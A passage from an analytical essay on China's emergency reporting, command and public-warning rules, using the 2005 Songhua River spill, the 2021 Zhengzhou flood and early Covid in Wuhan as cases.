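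Liu also checked accidents with two and three deaths, which lie on either side of a reporting threshold. The estimated number of three-death accidents fell by about 44 percent and that of two-death accidents by about 35 percent, although the two-death estimate is too uncertain to rely on. If officials had only been reporting three deaths as two, two-death accidents should have become more common. The drop in both suggests that some accidents may not have been reported at all.

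Both studies cover a system that has since changed. The central government dropped the national death quotas in 2016 without explaining why, and the Emergency Response Law was revised in 2024. The official figures have kept improving. Accidents fell by 9.4 percent and deaths by 7.7 percent in 2025, and no accident that year reached the top grade, according to 环球网's *2025年我国重特大事故为个位数 今年将深化重点行业领域全链条专项整治* (2026). Large accidents are hard to hide, so a year without a top-grade one is probably good news, but most workers die in small accidents, which would be the easiest to conceal.

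The same article reports that government inspectors found 4.9 major hazards per thousand inspections in early 2024, and 87.7 after two years of a campaign to find more. The rise came from inspectors responding to their superiors' demands, since the factories themselves had not become eighteen times more dangerous. If the hazards are real, this more honest reporting is useful. But the rise also shows how quickly local numbers follow central demand, which is a reason to be cautious about the article's other figures.

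### The Songhua River, 2005

On 13 November 2005, explosions at a petrochemical plant in the city of Jilin killed eight people and sent about 100 tonnes of benzene and related chemicals into the Songhua River. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of China National Petroleum Corporation, which the central government owns. The company and local officials could not hide the explosions, but they denied the pollution, which was less visible.

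Jilin province released water from a reservoir to dilute the chemicals, but did not tell Heilongjiang, the next province downstream, until 18 November. Heilongjiang's capital, Harbin, took most of its drinking water from the river. On 21 November the city announced that it would cut off the supply for four days, saying it needed to maintain the pipes. Residents didn't believe this and emptied the shops of bottled water, and the city soon had to admit that the river might be contaminated. The national environment agency publicly confirmed the pollution on 23 November, ten days after the explosions. Its head, Xie Zhenhua, resigned in early December.

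Officials in Jilin could not have kept the spill secret for more than about two weeks. The chemicals were drifting towards a city of several million people, in a river that Heilongjiang could test for itself, and would later cross into Russia. But the officials had reason to wait, because they could hope that the dilution would work and leave them nothing to report.

Because of the delay, Harbin lost several days in which it could have stored water and looked for other supplies. The central government also received some of the blame, although the usual account is that provinces keep it uninformed. Xie Zhenhua's agency complained that Jilin had reported late, but the State Council held the agency responsible for underestimating the spill, and Xie lost his post. Ministries have a good reason to want their own sources, since their officials can be punished even when a report reaches them late.

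The grading system would not have helped much, because a grade based on eight deaths does not account for poison in a river. Article 62 of the present law fits the case better because it includes a duty to alert neighboring areas. An alert also gives the neighbor information it can send to Beijing. Much like the rival provinces in Liu's study, Heilongjiang had good reason to complain about Jilin's officials and none to protect them.

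### Does direct reporting change the calculation?

Supporters of the revised law can reply that it changes this calculation. Direct reporting bypasses some of the people who could stop a report, and the new bans make it riskier for the rest to try. In the example above, raising the chance of discovery from 20 to 50 percent cuts the extra penalty needed from 40 points to 10. Slightly harsher penalties would have a much smaller effect, so the system's designers were right to change the reporting channel.

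Whether the chance of discovery really rises depends on who enters the data and who can stop them.

| Channel | Who sends the information | Who could hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Direct online report under Article 17 | The county government | The county's leaders |
| Skip-level report on a natural disaster | The county emergency bureau | The county's leaders, who control its appointments and budget |
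| Designated direct-reporting point | Staff at that office or company | Their own superiors, or the city, which learns of the report too |
| Automatic report | A sensor | Whoever owns or maintains the sensor |
| Complaint under Article 9 | Anyone | The office that receives or checks it |

The first row is the main weakness, because Article 17 gives the duty of direct reporting to the county government, which has the most to lose from the report. A faster connection to Beijing does not help if nobody in the county sends a report. It still helps once the county has decided to report, because it prevents the city and the province from softening or delaying what the county sends, and so removes two or three further decisions from the chain.

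Designated reporting points can be more independent because central and provincial departments choose them. But Jincheng also requires them to report to the city's Party committee and government. The city needs the information, at least to send ambulances. It also learns who reported and what they said, and can ask for a "correction" in the next update. A reporting point inside a local office has little protection against such requests, as the failure of the online disease reporting system in Wuhan in 2020 showed.

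Automatic reporting removes the human decision to report, but only for dangers that an instrument can measure. People still have to judge whether a cluster of strange pneumonia cases is a new disease. Automatic reporting works for earthquakes and, with some care, for gas in mines, although a mine owner can cover the sensor. Since 2021 the Criminal Law has made it an offence to disable safety monitors or falsify their data where this creates a real danger of a major accident.

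Not every field is moving towards direct reporting. The fire service's 2014 standard on reporting fires designated certain detachments as direct-reporting points, but a draft replacement from February 2025 deletes them. Ordinary digital reporting may have made them unnecessary. The change at least shows that officials don't always see direct reporting to the top as an obvious improvement.

A boss can usually stop a report without forbidding it. The easiest way is to ask for more checking, which sounds responsible and often is. Under the Jincheng notice, leaders must strictly review the content, format and wording of reports, but anyone who obstructs a report can be punished. A duty officer waiting for the county head to approve a paragraph cannot easily tell whether the head is reviewing the report or obstructing it. The 30-minute deadline for the phone call helps because nobody can review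 the wording of a call that has already taken place.

Superiors also have more ways to hear about an emergency than they did in 2005. Jincheng tells its offices to search the internet and new media for signs of emergencies, and a city that finds a video of a fire can demand an answer from the county within half an hour. This monitoring probably does more than the new bans to discourage officials from staying silent about emergencies the public can see. It is much less effective at stopping them from hiding how many people died in a building collapse or a flood. Officials in Zhengzhou concealed deaths from the 2021 flood even though people across the country had seen the flooding.

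The other way to change this calculation is to punish honest officials less for the emergency itself. The softened clause on discipline in the 2024 revision is a step in this direction. If a mayor promptly reports a flood that nobody could have prevented, *P* should be small, and the mayor has little reason to hide it. But officials have to trust before they report that the punishment will be light. Article 95 also lists failure to take preventive measures as grounds for punishment, and after a disaster an investigator can nearly always find a measure that someone should have taken.

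## Who takes command and when it passes to a higher level

A county that reports an explosion to the city stays in command of the rescue until a higher authority takes over. China's two main documents use different tests for when that should happen. Under the Emergency Response Law, it depends on whether the county can cope, while under the National Emergency Plan it depends on how serious the incident appears in a first assessment.

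### The county acts first

Because the county is responsible for emergencies in its area, Article 17 of the Emergency Response Law requires it to act at once, without waiting for instructions. If it cannot control the harm, a higher-level government takes over "unified leadership" of the response. The county's officials, doctors and firefighters keep working, but the higher-level government makes the main decisions.

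This default predates the 2024 revision, since Article 7 of the 2007 law already made counties responsible. The county still has to act first, although Wong reported in *China reinforces central emergency response law as vast swathes battle downpours, drought* that the revision had "boosted central leadership in emergency response". That description is fair for the new national arrangements for warnings and relief supplies.

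The law is a little vague about which government takes over. A county reports to the government "one level up", which is the city, but it asks a "higher-level" government to take over, which could also mean the province. A province that wanted to bypass the city and take over could therefore cite the wording of Article 17.

Article 18 covers events that cross an administrative boundary. If a fire spreads across two districts of one city, the city takes charge as their common superior. If it spreads across two counties in different cities, those cities can run the response together. They must set up a way to share information and coordinate, but the law does not specify which city makes the final decision if they disagree. When an event crosses a provincial border, as the Songhua River spill did, the only common superior is the State Council.

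The National Emergency Plan also lets the affected areas respond jointly without a superior taking charge. This should work for a forest fire that both sides want to put out. It is riskier for a polluted river, because the upstream government has a reason to understate the danger.

### Command by grade

The plan assigns command according to the incident grade.

| Grade on first assessment | Who commands "in principle" |
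|---|---|
| Especially serious | The province's Party committee and government |
| Serious | The province's Party committee and government |
| Relatively serious | The city's Party committee and government |
| Ordinary | The county's Party committee and government |

With 8 deaths, the chemical plant explosion therefore falls under the city's command, even if the county could put out the fire by itself. Under Article 17 alone, the county would keep command in that case. The two rules are compatible because the county acts in the first hour, when its people are already there, and the city takes over once someone has assessed the grade.

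Command can pass to a higher level on the basis of a first assessment, before anyone has an accurate count of the dead. But local officials usually make that assessment, so they can influence whether they lose command.

If an area can't handle an emergency, the next level up can either send support or take command. A county that needs pumps and doctors may get them and keep command, which makes it easier for its leaders to ask for help.

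When the emergency is over, whoever started a response ends it, so a county cannot end a response that the province started. Under Article 86, the government in charge must also announce the end. Legislators added that duty in the last days of debate in June 2024, according to the committee report that the gazette printed with Tang's speech.

### Deciding policy and running the response

Article 19 seems to contradict the plan. It makes the State Council, under the premier, responsible for studying, deciding on and deploying the response to especially serious emergencies, while the plan puts the province in command.

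Both can be right if the central leadership decides policy and the province runs operations. The central leadership decides what the response should achieve and what the country will commit to it, for example whether to send the army or cut off travel from a province. The province decides which districts to evacuate first and which hospitals take the injured. If the chemical plant fire threatened a reservoir that also supplied a neighbouring province, the central leadership would decide whether the neighbouring province had to go without the water. The province with the fire would still direct the crews trying to keep chemicals out of the reservoir.

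The plan supports this reading. Even a national command body set up by the leadership must refer important matters to the Party's central leadership and the State Council and report its progress to them, though it can decide on other requests from local authorities itself. The national nuclear emergency plan, as revised in 2013, divides the work similarly. The plant's operator is responsible for the on-site response and the province for the off-site response, while a national committee coordinates.

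The line between policy and operations is not always clear. Closing one railway station is an operational matter, but closing every station in a city of 11 million people affects the whole country. When Wuhan did this in January 2020, the central leadership had already stepped in. The plan does not define which matters are "important" enough to refer upward, so a cautious official will refer too many and lose time on each.

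### From guidance to a national command body

The central government can get involved without taking command. The table lists its main instruments, from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Who may create it | What it does | Legal force of its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Ministries and higher-level bureaus, as a standing duty | Advises and assists lower governments | Not binding, unless another law lets the ministry give orders |
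| Work group | The State Council under the law, and also the Party's central leadership under the plan | Guides the response on the spot | No force of its own under Article 20 |
| Forward headquarters | The Party's central leadership and the State Council, under the plan | Guides the response from near the scene | Unclear, because the law does not mention it |
| National command body | The State Council under the law, and the Party's central leadership with it under the plan | Directs and coordinates the response across regions and ministries | Same as an order of the State Council, if the State Council set it up |

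Work groups are common, and central commissions send them too. In July 2024 the National Disaster Reduction Commission responded to floods in Henan at level IV, the lowest national level, and sent a team to "guide and assist" local governments, according to China Daily's *China activates emergency responses in central, northwestern provinces* (2024). Sending a team is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has taken command. Local leaders will probably still follow the team's advice, because its members report to people who can end those leaders' careers.

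A forward headquarters is different from an on-site headquarters. Under Article 72, the government handling the emergency can set up an on-site headquarters, which commands every organisation and person entering the scene. Rescue teams must go where it sends them, but under the plan they act within their own chains of command. For example, the headquarters could send an army unit to a broken dike, but the unit's officers would direct the soldiers.

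To command a response at the national level, the leadership can use an existing body, such as the State Flood Control and Drought Relief Headquarters, or create a new one. Creating one requires approval from both the Party's central leadership and the State Council. The new body's members come from departments of the Party, the State Council and the Central Military Commission (which runs the armed forces), and from local Party committees and governments.

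One of its tasks is to manage relations between local leaders and centrally owned organisations in their area. The law already requires a company to obey lawful orders from the local government, but a mayor may struggle to enforce those orders against a large state company whose head has a higher rank. At a plant like the one in Jilin in 2005, a national body could settle such a dispute quickly.

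All these orders depend for their legal force on Article 20, which gives an emergency command body's orders the same force as those of the government that set up the body and makes that government legally liable for them.

Command bodies gave far-reaching orders well before the law contained this rule. *China's legal response to Covid-19*, published by Lex-Atlas: Covid-19, describes how Wuhan's command centre used numbered public notices in early 2020 to shut down public transport and later to close off the city's residential blocks.

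According to Wei's comparison of the drafts, the 2021 version allowed command bodies to issue orders and made the government at the same level answer for the consequences once the body had dissolved. The 2023 draft gave the orders equal force and made that government liable from the start. The final text makes the government that created the body liable, which avoids arguments over which level a temporary body belongs to. A company that lost money because of an unlawful closure can therefore pursue a claim against a permanent institution.

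Command bodies must also promptly file their orders with the standing committee of the people's congress, the legislature at the same level. The 2021 draft applied this duty only to governments. Filing lets legislators examine an order, but the order does not need their prior approval. When the response ends, the committee must receive a special report on it.

Officials who defy the leadership or command of a higher government face discipline under Article 95. The article does not cover officials who ignore a ministry's guidance, because a ministry is not a higher government. So a provincial governor who disagrees with a ministry can refuse its guidance until the State Council decides, but a mayor who disagrees with the province has to comply.

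### Who decides inside each level

The law and the plan also differ on who leads at each level. Under Article 19 of the law, a local command body consists of the head of the government, the heads of its departments, and officers of the fire service, the army and the armed police. The plan makes the Party secretary a joint leader of this body. Article 19 does not list the secretary, but the final text added "and others", which leaves room for one.

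Other recent documents follow the plan. In September 2024 the central leadership approved opinions on local emergency work, printed in Zhengzhou Evening News (2024). The opinions put townships and villages under the joint authority of the county's Party committee and government, and require both to bring work safety, firefighting and disaster relief under the county's emergency department. Shanghai's Party committee and government jointly issued the city's 2025 overall emergency plan under a Party document number, according to a notice from the city's emergency bureau.

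In practice the higher-ranking Party secretary usually makes the final decision, so when command passes from a city to a province, it passes in effect from the city's Party secretary to the province's. The order still goes out in the name of the government or its command body, because that gives it legal force. A company waiting for permission to reopen might deal only with government offices, while the Party committee makes the decision.

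This separates the person who decides from the institution that is legally liable. If a Party secretary insists on an unlawful closure and the command body orders it, the government is liable under Article 20. The Party can punish the secretary under its own rules, but the affected company has no claim against the Party committee under that article. Article 20 also has no rule for orders from a command body that the Party set up on its own.

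At the national level, the plan names the Party's central leadership before the State Council, so the premier does not have the final authority that Article 19 suggests. The premier would need the Party leadership in any case for a response that relied heavily on troops, because under Article 24 the armed forces take part on orders from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

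In February 2020, during the Wuhan lockdown, Xi called for a "centralized, unified, and highly efficient command system" with smooth coordination between ministries and territories (Yang 2026, *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*). The rules on command bodies and the joint role of Party and government partly meet this goal. They should reduce arguments about whose orders count once a response has begun.

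Yang doubts that changes of this kind address the main problem. In his account, Xi's reforms treated the early failures as weaknesses in institutions and capacity, and did not change the political incentives that led officials to put stability and control of information first. A clear chain of command does not help much if senior leaders learn of the emergency too late.

### The state of emergency

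None of these forms of command requires a state of emergency, which is a separate status under the constitution. A province can run a level I response and close its roads without one. Article 103 of the law reserves a state of emergency for especially serious emergencies that ordinary measures cannot control.

The NPC Standing Committee decides whether to declare a state of emergency in the whole country or in one or more provinces, and the president then proclaims it. The State Council can declare one only in part of a province, and governors and mayors cannot declare one.

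Before 2004, the constitution provided for martial law rather than a state of emergency. The State Council used that power in Lhasa and in parts of Beijing in 1989. In 2004, after SARS, the legislature amended the constitution to cover disasters and epidemics as well as unrest. In the USC US-China Institute's translation, the amendment on the Standing Committee's powers replaces "the imposition of martial law" with "entering into the state of emergency" and does not change the areas where the power can apply.

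As of August 2022, no one had used the new power to declare a state of emergency, according to NPC Observer's *“State of Emergency” and Enforcement of China’s “Zero-Covid” Policy* (2022), and no declaration has been reported since. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19 describes this as puzzling, given how severe the lockdowns were. Without a declaration, the constitution and the laws protecting basic rights should have applied as normal, so the legality of many lockdown measures is in doubt.

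The most likely explanation is that officials could do what they wanted without a declaration. During the pandemic, police often relied on a public order law that let them fine people up to 500 yuan or detain them for five to ten days for disobeying government orders issued in a "state of emergency". The law professor Tong Zhiwei and many other scholars argued that this phrase had its constitutional meaning, so the police could not use the clause until the Standing Committee or the State Council had declared a state of emergency.

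Most courts sided with the police, according to NPC Observer. In a 2019 case, police in Sichuan had detained a woman for ten days for burning mulberry branches at the edge of a forest during a fire ban. The court upheld the detention, reasoning that governments at all levels could issue such orders for emergencies in their own areas. Police had also used the clause for typhoon warnings and smog. But in 2020 a court in Shanxi refused to treat a notice about protecting the Yellow River's banks as an emergency order.

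Declaring a state of emergency would add even less today, because the revised Article 73 explicitly allows local governments to limit movement and impose closed management. It would also leave much to be improvised, because the legislature never passed a separate law on states of emergency. Article 103 leaves the extraordinary measures to existing laws or a new decision by the Standing Committee, and it does not specify who would command the response.

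### What triggers a transfer

Command can move to a higher level because a local government asks for help, the incident reaches a threshold, or a higher authority decides to step in.

A request for a higher level to take command works well when local leaders are honest about their limits. Article 17 has no test for when a county "cannot effectively control" the harm, so county leaders have to judge their own performance. Making the request also means admitting failure, so a leader who expects a fire to be out by morning may well wait.

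When command passes to a higher level at a fixed threshold, nobody has to admit failure. Responsibility for the chemical plant explosion would pass to the province at the tenth death, however well the city was doing, and to the State Council if toxic smoke drifted into another province. But the transfer can't happen until someone has counted the deaths or noticed the smoke.

A higher authority can also step in when no one has requested it and no threshold has been met. Under the plan, an existing national command body can take over coordination "when necessary", and the leadership can approve a new one. The plan does not define "necessary", so local officials cannot predict when this will happen.

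The lack of a definition helps when a new disease has killed only one person. One death would not move command to a higher level, and the county might believe it can cope. The central leadership could still take charge that day, but only if someone had told it about the disease and convinced it that the danger was real.

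## Who may warn the public

Chinese law treats reporting a danger to higher authorities and warning the public as separate matters. The central leadership needs a report to step in early, but people who live near the danger can't protect themselves unless someone warns them too. An official who reports a cracked dam to the province may have no power to warn the village below it.

The rules depend on who is speaking and when. A government issues warnings before an event, and the authorities release official information after it. Anyone else, including a doctor or engineer who noticed the danger first, speaks as a private person and is subject to the ban on false information.

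### Issuing and cancelling a warning

Under Article 64 of the Emergency Response Law, local governments at county level and above must issue a warning when a foreseeable natural disaster, accident or public health emergency is about to happen or has become more likely. The government declares that the area has entered a "warning period", reports to the next level up, and tells the local garrison and any neighbouring governments whose areas may be affected. Article 64 does not require approval from a higher level, but the government must act within the powers and procedures set by other laws and the State Council, such as the separate rules for disease warnings.

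The National Emergency Plan also lets a government authorise a department or an emergency command body to issue warnings. For example, a city's weather bureau issues rainstorm warnings in its own name. A factory, hospital or university cannot issue an official warning, even if it has good information.

Each warning must state the type of emergency, the warning level, when the danger starts, which area it may affect, what people should look out for and do, and who issued the warning and when. Wei's comparison of the drafts shows that legislators added this list in the December 2023 draft, which also required broadcasters, newspapers, internet companies and phone operators to carry warnings quickly and free of charge. Busy public places must assign someone to receive warnings and pass them on. Under the plan, officials are to use gongs and whistles or knock on doors to warn people whom a text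 message may not reach, such as the elderly, remote villagers and anyone asleep.

At the blue and yellow warning levels, the government mainly monitors and advises, but it must also "manage" news coverage of its forecasts. At orange and red, Article 67 requires only "one or more" measures from a list that includes evacuations and closures. A mayor can therefore comply after a red warning by putting the fire brigade on standby, even if every school and office stays open. Under the plan, authorities can also stagger working hours or suspend classes, work, business and transport, but only "when necessary".

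Once the danger has passed, Article 70 requires the government to cancel the warning, which also ends the warning period and any measures taken under it. It is easy to tell when a storm has passed. But if engineers suspect a fault in a dam, proving that the dam is safe could take weeks, so a mayor who issues a warning may not know when they can withdraw it.

Officials who issue a warning late, or who fail to take the measures it calls for, face discipline under Article 95 if harm results. The article does not list needless warnings as grounds for punishment. That should encourage officials to warn early, although superiors can still count an unnecessary shutdown against a mayor when deciding promotions.

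### Public security threats

The rules on public warnings do not apply to public security emergencies, such as terrorist attacks, which officials only have to report to higher authorities. The law does not forbid warnings, so police could tell people to stay away from a railway station. Leaving the choice to officials makes sense when a warning would alert the attackers. It is harder to defend when the people at risk could avoid the place, because officials can stay silent without breaking any rule on warnings.

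Once a public security emergency has begun, the government can seal off places, check identity papers and control supplies of fuel, power and water. The general duty in Article 7 to publish information promptly then also applies, because that article covers all four kinds of emergency.

### The Zhengzhou flood of July 2021

On 20 July 2021, 624.1 millimetres of rain fell at the main weather station in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. The city normally gets about 641 millimetres in a year. The State Council's investigation found that the flood left 380 people dead or missing in Zhengzhou and 18 elsewhere in Henan (*国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问*, Zhengzhou Daily, 2022).

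The city's weather bureau posted five red warnings about the storm on social media before the evening of 20 July, the first on 19 July, according to Sixth Tone's *Red Alert* (2021). The city government was much slower to act. The table combines the investigators' findings with the times of the city's own notices, which the local paper printed the next morning.

| Time on 20 July | What happened |
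|---|---|
| Before 11:00 | The city is at response level IV, the lowest, despite red warnings since the previous day |
| 11:00 | The city's flood headquarters raises the response to level II |
| 13:00–15:00 | More than 90 percent of the deaths and disappearances in the hill areas west of the city occur |
| 16:01 | The weather bureau issues its fifth red warning |
| 16:30 | The flood headquarters raises the response to level I |

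In the hill areas, 251 people died or disappeared. So at least 226 of them, about six in ten of Zhengzhou's victims, were dead or missing before the city raised its response to the highest level. The first red warning came at least 13 hours before those two deadly hours in the early afternoon.

The investigators put much of the blame on the city's leaders, who had assumed that rain in northern China would not be very heavy and that the main risks were the Yellow River and the reservoirs. On 20 July most of them were travelling between trouble spots. Some turned up at the same place, others got stuck on the road, and no city leader was in the command centre at the critical time. Zhengzhou also had four command bodies with overlapping duties, for floods, urban flooding, weather disasters and landslides.

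But the warnings also failed because they did not require schools or businesses to close. The weather bureau could issue a red warning, but it was up to the government to suspend classes or business, and it did not. Dialogue Earth reports that the city advised people to stagger their journeys to work only after most had arrived.

A red warning without an order leaves each person to decide alone. An office worker who stayed home that morning risked losing a day's pay, and could take the open office and running subway as signs that the authorities were not worried. An employer who closed would lose business to those who stayed open. An order to close removes these problems because everyone stops at once. The investigators found that most victims died in scattered places while going about their normal activities. Fourteen died on subway line 5, and six died in a road tunnel that its managers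 and other departments had been slow to close.

The government's report concluded that many of the deaths in Zhengzhou were preventable, according to Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*. No warning could have prevented the flooding itself, because the rain in the urban area was 1.6 to 2.5 times what the drainage plan allowed for. In a single hour, 201.9 millimetres fell, a record for mainland China. The central leadership demoted the city's Party secretary, Xu Liyi. Henan took action against 89 more officials, including the mayor, and police arrested eight people from the companies involved.

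### Linking warnings to closures

The investigators found that the city had confused forecasts with warnings, that separate departments issued warnings, and that the protective measures were not compulsory. They said many other places had similar problems. They recommended setting numerical triggers for warnings and responses, linking the two, and requiring gatherings, classes and business to be suspended where the rules call for it. They also wanted a senior leader to stay in the command centre whenever others went to disaster sites.

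The national rules now contain part of this. The draft law of December 2021, published a month before the investigators reported, did not include the required contents of a warning or the fast channels for spreading it, but the next draft did. Under the 2025 plan, a city can also start a response before a flood begins.

The law still lets a government choose measures from a list, and the plan still leaves suspensions to officials' judgment, so neither requires schools to close under a red warning. Any requirement to close automatically has to come from more specific rules or from the city's own plan.

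Given how Zhengzhou's leaders judged the risk in 2021, a written rule that automatically closes the city after a red warning seems better than this flexibility, at least for rain, where forecasters have reliable measurements to base it on. The rule would also protect the mayor, who could point to it instead of defending a personal judgment. But if only one red rain warning in twenty led to a deadly flood, the rule would close the city nineteen times for nothing, and people might start to ignore it.

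Zhengzhou has become much quicker to shut down. On 7 August 2025 the city's flood authority raised its response from level IV to level III at 1 pm, and a red rainstorm warning followed at 1:20 pm. The city suspended production, business and classes everywhere (Shi and Liu, 2025, *Zhengzhou issues flood alert, orders closures amid heavy rainfall*). It shut down at the second-lowest response level, whereas in 2021 it had stayed open at level II, one level higher. The order still came in the middle of a working day, when many people were presumably at work and some districts had already had more than 100 millimetres of rain. The forecast was also for far less rain than fell in 2021.

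### Official information after an event

After an event, Article 7 requires governments and their departments to publish information about it promptly, along with their decisions, orders and measures. The plan specifies who speaks and in what order information is released. The authorities first give brief facts, then initial findings and the measures they have taken, and then updates, so a government can speak before it has a final count.

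| Situation | Who releases information |
|---|---|
| Most emergencies | The local Party committee, government and departments concerned |
| A serious or especially serious emergency with heavy casualties or a large effect on society | The province's Party committee and government, or the central department leading the response |
| A national response | The national command body, or the Central Propaganda Department together with the department leading the response |

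In the chemical plant example, local authorities would speak to the public while the death toll was 8. Once it reached 31, the province or the central department leading the response would do so.

The Emergency Response Law does not mention the Central Propaganda Department, the Party body that supervises the news media. The plan makes the department partly responsible for national announcements but does not specify when it should speak instead of the command body. Its involvement can stop ministries from contradicting each other in public, which is useful when people need to know whether to leave their homes. However, the department also has authority over the editors who might question the official account it shapes.

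The plan sets a target of holding the first press conference within 24 hours "in ordinary circumstances". The target comes after the rules for serious and national emergencies, so it probably applies mainly to those, and the published text does not define when the 24 hours begin. The target puts useful pressure on a government that would rather wait, but a press conference is no substitute for a warning, since most of Zhengzhou's victims died within a few hours.

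Official figures can also be unreliable when the reports behind them are. Caixin's *What the Deadly Zhengzhou Floods Teach Us* (2021) cited official data from 23 July 2021 showing at least 51 deaths in Zhengzhou. Global Times' *State Council Sets Up Investigation Team to Carry Out Truthful Review* (2021) reported that the toll for the province had reached 302 by early August. The following January, investigators counted 398 people dead or missing.

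Some of that rise was normal, because rescuers go on finding bodies after a flood. But the investigators found that officials had concealed 139 deaths and disappearances at various stages, equal to more than a third of Zhengzhou's final toll. The city authorities hid 75, the counties 49, and the townships and street offices 15. The city hid more than all the levels below it combined, although concealment is often described as something the lowest officials do to their superiors.

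Officials can also disguise how people died. When floodwater entered an aluminium works in Dengfeng, one of the hill cities, it reacted with molten metal and caused an explosion that killed five people. The township's Party committee and government misreported the cause of the deaths and used reconstruction subsidies to compensate the families. Caixin's *The Zhengzhou Disaster Cover-Up Spotlights a Longstanding Reflex* (2022), an opinion article, welcomed the investigation as a step towards openness, but argued that underreporting remained a systemic practice among local authorities. The investigation examined only one disaster, so it is better evidence of openness than of a systemic practice. It shows that the central government will publish a damaging finding about a provincial capital, in this case six months after the event.

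### Journalists

Reporters at the scene could expose a false count much sooner. Article 8 requires governments to "serve and guide" the news media and to support them in reporting and in *yulun jiandu* (literally "supervision by public opinion"), which usually means press scrutiny of officials. The media must report on emergencies promptly, accurately, objectively and fairly.

Jiang reported that Hou Xiaoguang of the Legislative Affairs Commission presented the article, together with governments' duty to publish information promptly, as support for the press. Many reporters were not persuaded. *Revised Chinese law sparks concerns over tighter news reporting controls during emergencies* (Aw, 2024) quoted Ms Yuan, a Beijing newspaper reporter, who thought the real aim was to promote the official account and keep journalists away from the people affected. Part of the alarm may come from translation,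 since Aw's report has governments supporting the media in "control of discussions", which almost reverses the meaning of *yulun jiandu*. Governments' duty to "guide" the media is a better reason to worry.

The State Council Information Office replied that critics had misunderstood the changes, which were meant "precisely to better protect journalists' legitimate interview rights". The semi-official All China Journalists' Association called the concerns "unnecessary" and expected the new direct reporting system to speed up the release of information. But that system carries information to higher officials, who still have to decide what to publish.

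Reporters already had trouble with local officials before the law changed. In March 2024 officials in Hebei province shoved reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV during live coverage of a deadly gas explosion. The journalists' association criticised the officials, and the city apologised. Another reporter, Mr Cai, told Aw that police in Suzhou had asked him to leave while he was covering a fatal stabbing. He expected this to continue because authorities could argue that such incidents were not emergencies. The 2025 plan makes that argument a little harder, since it lists criminal cases among public security emergencies.

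But a reporter at the state-owned China Media Group told Aw that the changes were good for the media overall. He said that a single witness may be unrepresentative, and that official press conferences help small papers that could not otherwise cover an emergency. He also said that many pandemic restrictions had stayed in place, and that reporters used to have more freedom to find their own interviewees.

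Article 8 is weak because it has no penalty behind it. Article 95 lists nine grounds for disciplining officials, and keeping journalists away from a disaster is not one of them. The ban on obstructing reports covers reports to the authorities (*baogao*), not news coverage (*baodao*). A reporter whom officials turn away can complain under Article 9, but will rarely get an answer while the event is still news.

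### People who speak early

Article 7 bans fabricating or deliberately spreading false information about an emergency. The 2021 draft banned spreading false information without requiring intent. The 2023 draft added "deliberately", which matters to anyone who passes on a warning in good faith.

Under Article 97, people who make up and spread false information, or knowingly spread it, receive a warning and an order to correct it. If the consequences are serious, the authorities can suspend a business or revoke its licence, so news outlets risk a heavier penalty than private individuals. Public employees also face discipline. More serious cases can go to the police or the courts. Under the Criminal Law, someone who invents a disaster or an epidemic online and seriously disrupts public order can go to prison for up to three years, or up to seven if the consequences are serious.

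Neither an honest mistake nor incomplete information breaks Article 7 or Article 97. If incomplete information might affect social stability, the government must publish accurate information in response. On paper, this protects early warnings fairly well, since they are nearly always incomplete. Experts who criticised the second draft had feared that the ban would restrict coverage anyway.

Suppose an engineer sees water seeping through a dam at night and messages people downstream that it may fail. Article 60 of the Emergency Response Law requires the engineer to report the leak to the authorities at once. The law does not forbid warning the neighbours too, as long as the engineer does not present the message as an official warning. But if the dam holds, local officials may call the message a rumour. The local police, who answer to the same government that may have ignored the leak, will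 then decide whether the engineer lied.

The engineer might later win in court, but the police act first. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for a message to colleagues about a new illness. The word "deliberately" should make such a reprimand harder under this law today, but only if the police take an honest belief seriously before anyone knows whether it is right.

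Many doctors and engineers work for public hospitals or state companies, which can also discipline them for speaking without permission. The secrecy law may cover some of what they know. Confidentiality under Article 9 covers only people who complain to the authorities, so someone who goes to the public first does not get it.

Article 101, which legislators added in the final text, might help in a few cases. It applies the necessity rules in the Civil Code and the Criminal Law to people who act to save themselves or others from danger. Those rules can excuse conduct that would otherwise be unlawful, but only if the danger is already happening. The article would therefore be more likely to protect an engineer who sounds the siren as the dam gives way than one who sounds it the night before.

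## Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

Covid-19 first spread in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province. By the last week of December 2019, some doctors in Wuhan suspected a disease like SARS, but the public did not learn until 20 January 2020 that it was spreading from person to person. Officials in Wuhan and Beijing have given different accounts of who caused the delay. The dispute is partly legal, because two statutes differed on who could warn the public.

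### Two laws on who could warn

The infectious disease law then in force was the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Prevention and Treatment* (2013). Article 38 made the national health ministry "responsible for announcing to the public information on the epidemic situation" when a disease broke out. The ministry, called the National Health Commission since 2018, could authorise provincial health departments to publish news of the outbreak in their own areas. Under Article 19, the ministry or provincial governments issued disease warnings, and neither article gave cities a role.

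By contrast, Article 43 of the older version of the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007) required every local government from the county level up to "give an alarm of the appropriate grade" when a health emergency threatened. Article 64 of the present law has the same requirement.

Article 43 therefore required Wuhan to issue a warning, but the disease law gave it no power to do so. A lawyer could reconcile the two, because Article 43 applied only within the limits set by other laws, and the disease law took precedence anyway as the more specific law. On that reading, the city had to wait for the province or the ministry. The mayor could still have cited Article 43 to justify a warning, but waiting was legally safer.

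Other decisions needed less permission, or more.

| Decision | Who could take it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Report cases to Beijing | Local health departments, which had to do so immediately | Disease law, Article 33 |
| Publish news of an outbreak | The ministry, or a provincial health department it authorised | Disease law, Article 38 |
| Cancel gatherings, close schools and businesses | Local governments, if the next level up agreed | Disease law, Article 42 |
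| Apply the strictest controls to a disease of unknown cause | The ministry, if the State Council approved | Disease law, Article 4 |
| Seal off a large city | The State Council | Disease law, Article 43 |

Article 49 of the 2007 emergency law also let the government in charge of a response suspend crowded events, and did not mention approval from above. So Wuhan needed Beijing's permission to tell the public about the disease, but it could report the disease to Beijing without anyone's permission and needed at most the province's approval to cancel a banquet.

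### What the hospitals knew in December

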